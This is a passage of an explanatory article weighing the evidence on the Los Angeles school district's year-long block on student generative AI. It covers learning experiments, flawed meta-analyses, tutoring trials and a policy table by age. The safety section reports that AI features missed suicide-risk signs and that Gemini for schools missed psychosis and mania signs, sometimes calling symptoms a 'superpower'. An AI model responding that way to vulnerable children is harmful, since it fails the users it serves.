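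Blocking AI for a year won't repair that trust. In April, LAUSD announced a public report on technology contracts. The report could help if it shows what each product costs and how the district chose it. The district could also release the competing bids for Ed.

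## Is there good evidence for keeping generative AI from students?

There is good evidence that students can learn less when a chatbot does their work for them. The case for keeping all generative AI from all students is much weaker, because researchers have tested few of these tools in American schools and hardly any with young children.

Parents, board members and outside experts have argued mostly about learning and safety, and about students who might lose something useful.

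### When a chatbot does the work

Diane Ravitch's complaint that AI lets students skip the work has experimental support. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happened when students practised maths with a chatbot and then lost access to it. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in 9th to 11th grade, mostly aged 14 to 17. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025.

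*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment at one large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Researchers ran four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classrooms. In each session, a teacher explained the material, the students practised, and then everyone took an exam without computers, books or notes. The groups differed only in how they practised. One group used textbooks and class notes, and another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which looked the same as GPT Base but had hidden instructions, designed by teachers, to give hints instead of answers.

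| Practice tool | Practice score, compared with textbooks | Exam score, compared with textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and they copied its mistakes. A current chatbot would make far fewer errors in school maths, which could change the result in either direction. Students would copy fewer wrong methods, but copying would get them the right answer more often.

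The researchers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions, so they can't say how much of the difference came from the hints and how much from accurate answers. The safeguards only prevented a loss, since students who practised with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than those who had used textbooks. The experiment is a good reason to refuse an unrestricted chatbot for maths practice, but it does not show that a carefully designed one is either harmful or worth buying. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it did not measure what students remembered months later.

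For a Stanford University review updated in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked for other studies that could establish cause and effect. They found 52, of which 42 were about tools for students. Much of this research took place at universities. Only five of the student studies were in American schools, and all five were new since the review's first version in March.

Several of the studies had results similar to those of the Turkish one. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American college students who mostly had AI draft their essays produced better ones with it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it.

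The evidence closest to ordinary American homework comes from a maths platform that schools and colleges use for practice. Rismanchian and colleagues compared text problems, which students could easily paste into ChatGPT, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, and they did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. The researchers inferred from this pattern that students were cheating, but did not observe it directly. Any other explanation would have to affect text problems but not graph problems. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that this "cognitive surrender" might also be happening in writing and science.

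In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited by Axios, 55% of teachers said students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said AI made it harder to tell what students knew.

These findings are the best argument for the moratorium, but they mostly concern students who use a chatbot however they like. Los Angeles's earlier rule already limited students to approved tools under a teacher's direction, and the filter can't stop a student from doing homework with ChatGPT on a phone.

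### AI as a tutor

People who want AI in schools usually want it to explain ideas, ask questions or check students' working. Walker and colleagues found more favourable, though still mixed, results for this kind of use. American high-school students who learned from an interactive AI tool did better than those with a digital textbook, immediately and several days later. In another study in American schools, students who had AI support showed no significant overall gain on a delayed test.

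Supporters of student AI use have often relied on meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one average. A widely cited one reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning across 51 studies. Springer Nature withdrew it in April 2026, almost a year after publishing it, because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

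The problem is much wider than one paper. Patrick O'Neill audited 14 published meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in every one. Ben Williamson, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes the audit in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* and quotes O'Neill's verdict that "methodological failure is chronic". In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), František Bartoš and colleagues analysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. They found severe publication bias, meaning favourable results were more likely to be published, and enormous variation between studies. They concluded that the evidence "does not warrant concrete recommendations for educational practice or policy".

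The evidence doesn't support bans either. The evidence that AI benefits students is unreliable, but that doesn't show that AI harms them, and Bartoš and colleagues think it plausible that AI helps students learn.

Williamson worries that technology companies will fill the gap with their own research. Google is running trials of its AI tutors in schools in Sierra Leone and the UK, and OpenAI has built tools to measure what students learn from ChatGPT. Given its dealings with Apple, Pearson and AllHere, the district should check who paid for a study before relying on it.

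In *LLAMA LIMA*, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) try to produce a more trustworthy average of AI's effect on maths scores. They search for new experiments every two months, remove studies that prove unsuitable and publish a revised result. Their November version covers 37 studies and 6,061 people, from preschoolers to adults. On average, AI raised maths scores by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 70th percentile.

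But the largest studies are less encouraging. Three of them include half of all participants, and their effects were 0.03, 0.15 and 0.34. The 0.03 is for the Turkish experiment, with both chatbots combined. Strohmaier and colleagues found weak evidence against publication bias, so the small studies may be sound. But a district that buys software for hundreds of thousands of students should expect effects closer to those in the large studies.

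They also found that AI helped most when it added to a teacher's lessons, with an average effect of 0.68. In the four studies where it replaced the teacher, the average effect was 0.09, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or negative.

In *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford centre that studies tutoring, classed the effectiveness of AI tutoring without a human as unknown. Tutoring by people, in groups of up to four, is among the best-supported ways to help students catch up, with gains of three to more than 15 months of learning.

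Students often don't use AI tutors when they have them. In trials in two American districts, elementary students had an AI reading tutor, and some also had a person who checked in and encouraged them. Among those without check-ins, 40% to 47% never opened the program. Average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, K-12 Dive reported, compared with a recommended 90 minutes of tutoring a week. The check-ins added one to four minutes a week, and reading scores did not improve.

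Carly Robinson, who led the research, told Chalkbeat that this did not necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because students hadn't used it enough to find out (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026). The curriculum on Los Angeles's iPads also got little use. Low use is a good reason not to spend much on AI tutors, but it is a weak reason to block them, because a program is unlikely to do much harm to students who rarely use it.

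### How little research covers young children

Chris Agnew, who worked on the Stanford evidence review, said in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is very little research on AI in early childhood or pre-kindergarten.

The maths studies appear to offer some evidence that AI helps primary pupils learn. Strohmaier and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.83 standard deviations for these pupils, higher than for any other age group. But the estimate comes from 12 studies, half of which had 51 participants or fewer. One had 24 participants and tested AI help for families playing with building blocks. The largest study that covered only primary pupils had 114 participants and found an effect of 0.09. In three of the 12, the children did not use AI themselves. Instead, it helped teachers or researchers prepare material, which Los Angeles still allows.

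This evidence is neither a strong reason to give young children chatbots nor proof that AI harms them. Los Angeles had excluded children under 13 from using them even before the moratorium. Both sides are mostly guessing about six-year-olds, and a district can reasonably wait when the possible benefit is so uncertain.

### Safety

Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families and campaigns for stronger protections for children, tested two AI features in Google Search, AI Overview and AI Mode. Torney, who leads its AI assessments, reported that they completed all 180 homework assignments testers gave them. They also failed in all five categories of severe harm, one of which was missing signs that a user was at risk of suicide. The organisation gave them its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

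The homework result shows what the software can do, but not how often students ask it to. The safety failures are more serious because a single missed warning could do great harm. Still, a failed category doesn't show how often a student would get a dangerous reply.

Common Sense Media rated AI Overview worse than the school version of Gemini, which the moratorium already covered. Safety testing therefore supports the district's November decision to hide AI Overview's summaries at least as strongly as it supports the original block.

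The testers had several objections to Gemini for schools. It treated a sixth-grader like a high-school senior, and students could easily leave its tutoring mode and have it write a full essay. In conversations on 13 mental health topics, it missed signs of psychosis and mania, and sometimes described symptoms as strengths, such as a "superpower". Once a school turns Gemini on, administrators can't stop students from discussing personal problems with it. These are good reasons not to give children a general chatbot, but they apply much less to a program that only checks algebra.

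LAist published a report on a dispute over AI images at a Los Angeles Unified elementary school, which parents called "Pippigate". Critics questioned whether schools and parents had the time or resources to make sure software was safe. The age limit evidently did not keep AI out of elementary schools, which supports blocking it with a filter instead of relying on a rule.

The American Psychological Association published a report on educational technology on 3 September. According to Oliveira's *New York and Los Angeles Ban Student-Facing AI (For Now)*, the report urged schools to check carefully that products help students learn and named generative AI as a particular risk. Nicole Barnes, the report's lead author, criticized companies for often presenting heavy use of an app as proof of learning.

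She welcomed the restrictions in both cities as a pause, and said schools didn't have to let "the market or outside forces set the speed of childhood". She advised schools to look for evidence of learning before choosing a tool. Very few AI products could meet that standard today, so her advice supports keeping most of them out for now. But following it would mean judging each product separately, and the Los Angeles block treats them all alike.

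### Older students

EdSource reported in October that students and education experts had mixed reactions to the restrictions. The objections are strongest for high schools, where the moratorium took away access students already had. Lifting it there would give teachers some discretion again.

Board member Nick Melvoin argues that older teenagers need to understand the technology, and research on adults gives his argument a little support. In a study that Walker and colleagues reviewed, the people who learned most from an AI tool were better at writing requests and checking the answers. But nobody has shown that high-school students need regular access to develop these skills. A teacher could show a class a chatbot's mistakes without giving every student an account.

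There is better evidence for involving a teacher. In the maths studies, the average effect was 0.92 when AI was part of a whole-class lesson and 0.41 when students worked with it individually. That favours something like the district's earlier rule over both a complete block and free access, provided that teachers know how to handle AI. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, more than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on this.

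Jing Lei, who studies educational technology at Syracuse University, thinks schools that ban or allow technology must also look at how students use it. She told the *Los Angeles Times* that twenty minutes of use can be "20 minutes too many" if nobody has designed them for learning (Syracuse University, *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times*, 2026). The research on tutoring supports her, since the same kind of chatbot helped or harmed students depending on what they asked it to do.

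Meg Leta Jones, the Georgetown professor, told Education Week that AI's effect on students was largely untested. On that view, companies should have to show that their products are safe and useful before schools adopt them. Melvoin instead gives weight to what teenagers might miss while they wait.

Dan Clark, a middle-school teacher in St. Louis, favors explaining restrictions to students. When his school turned off AI summaries in search, students asked why, and their questions led him to start a discussion. He told Oliveira that a ban nobody may discuss was "a Band-Aid on a much bigger problem". Los Angeles did not announce its block, so teachers there had little chance to hold a similar discussion at the start of term.

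### Students who might lose more

The block affects homework unequally, but it is unclear which students benefit. A student with only a district Chromebook misses the help that a classmate with a family laptop gets by using ChatGPT to understand a hard chapter. But if the classmate has ChatGPT write the essay, the block may have protected the first student's learning. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI widens or narrows gaps between students.

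Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has "a lot of benefits" for students with special needs and those learning English, because it lets teachers adapt lessons. Jackson did not defend any particular product and thought it was too early to judge any district's policy. In one encouraging experiment, chatbots helped primary pupils with dyslexia solve arithmetic word problems. The effect was very large, at 1.28 standard deviations, but the study had only 83 participants, and effects of that size often shrink in bigger trials.

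Average results are the wrong test for many disabled students, because a program that lets one child read a worksheet is useful to that child even if it does nothing for the rest of the class. The clearest weakness in the Los Angeles policy is that it has no published exemption from the AI block for assistive software.

### The reading argument

Jaime Casap fears that the backlash will deprive children of help with reading. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an opinion article for EdSurge, he defends an AI screening test from Amira, which makes the reading tutor used in some New York schools. The test detects where young children stumble as they read aloud. Casap spent 15 years as a Google executive promoting classroom technology, and Google sells laptops and AI to schools. He concedes that most educational technology has not earned the public's trust.

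His main evidence comes from New Mexico, which had required schools to use the screener up to 2nd grade. The screener flagged 16.7% of first-graders for signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates, compared with 45% under the previous computer test. Casap says the old test often mistook children who were still learning English for children with dyslexia. If so, the new one should leave more money for those who need help. But a test can flag the right number of children and still pick the wrong ones, and the figures don't show that anyone learned to read better.

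Parents' objections were mostly about privacy, including what Amira does with recordings of children's voices. The company says it does not use them commercially.

Amira's tutor is a different product from its screener. In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Wendy Graham, a New Mexico teacher, said the tutor had made her daughter define "usually", a word the girl understood but had trouble sounding out. Susanna Loeb, who runs the Stanford tutoring centre, said there was no solid research showing that AI tutoring works at scale in the United States. Mark Angel, Amira's chief executive, replied that independent teams had repeatedly found benefits from the company's approach.

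Casap's argument is weaker against Los Angeles than against New York, where officials said their rule would apply to Amira's tutor. He says the screener is not a generative tool like a chatbot, so a block on generative AI need not affect it. The Los Angeles screen-time policy also exempts district and state tests. But he is right that officials should say which kinds of AI they mean, because schools may otherwise stop using a useful test when they block ChatGPT.

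### Teachers' own use

Los Angeles exempts teachers from the moratorium, and early research on teachers' use of AI is also mixed. According to Walker and colleagues, AI can save teachers time on lesson planning and help them give more and better feedback. In a study of live online tutoring, a system that suggested what tutors might say next made their students four percentage points more likely to master a topic. For students of low-rated tutors, the increase was nine points.

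An experiment with less favourable results followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high-school students at a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the maths experiment, told FutureEd that teachers seemed to be letting AI produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own. This appears to be the study that Walker and colleagues cite as finding that giving teachers an AI assistant reduced students' motivation and confidence, and lowered achievement in the classes of weaker teachers. Teachers' use of AI can therefore harm students who don't use it themselves, and the moratorium adds no rules to prevent that.

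### What the evidence supports at each age

The table gives the policy that best fits the research so far. The middle-school row is the least certain because few studies covered that age group separately.

| Students | Ordinary chatbots and AI search | Tutors and practice programs with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | Keep them out, because of the safety tests and the lack of reliable evidence of benefit | Use only in small trials |
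| Middle school | Keep them out of independent work | Use in supervised trials |
| High school | Keep them out of practice and essay drafting, but let teachers run lessons about them | Allow when a teacher directs the work, and test students afterwards without AI |

Assistive software needs a separate decision for each student at any age.

On this reading, the Los Angeles block is reasonable for younger children but broader than the evidence supports for high-school students. New York's high-school pilots fit the research better.

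### How will Los Angeles judge the year?

The district does not appear to have published any measure of whether the moratorium worked, or any criteria for the AI review described in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026).

Neither the filter's time logs nor the district's planned survey will show whether students learned more. Students can misjudge their own learning, as they did in the Turkish experiment. Those who used GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, although they did worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done much better than they had.

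The district also won't be able to tell from test scores whether the block helps students, because it covers all of them and leaves no comparison group within the district. The district could compare its scores with those in Chicago or Clark County, Nevada, which allow approved tools, but those districts differ from Los Angeles in many other ways. A comparison with last year would be just as hard to interpret, because the new screen-time limits, which reach middle and high schools in January, could also affect scores.

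The district could still run a small trial in the spring. Some high-school classes could use an approved AI tutor under a teacher's direction while similar classes did the same work without it. All the classes could then take the same test without AI. Staff would have to choose the tool and the test before the trial began. Even then, the company might change its product before the results came out, as the SCALE Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* warns.
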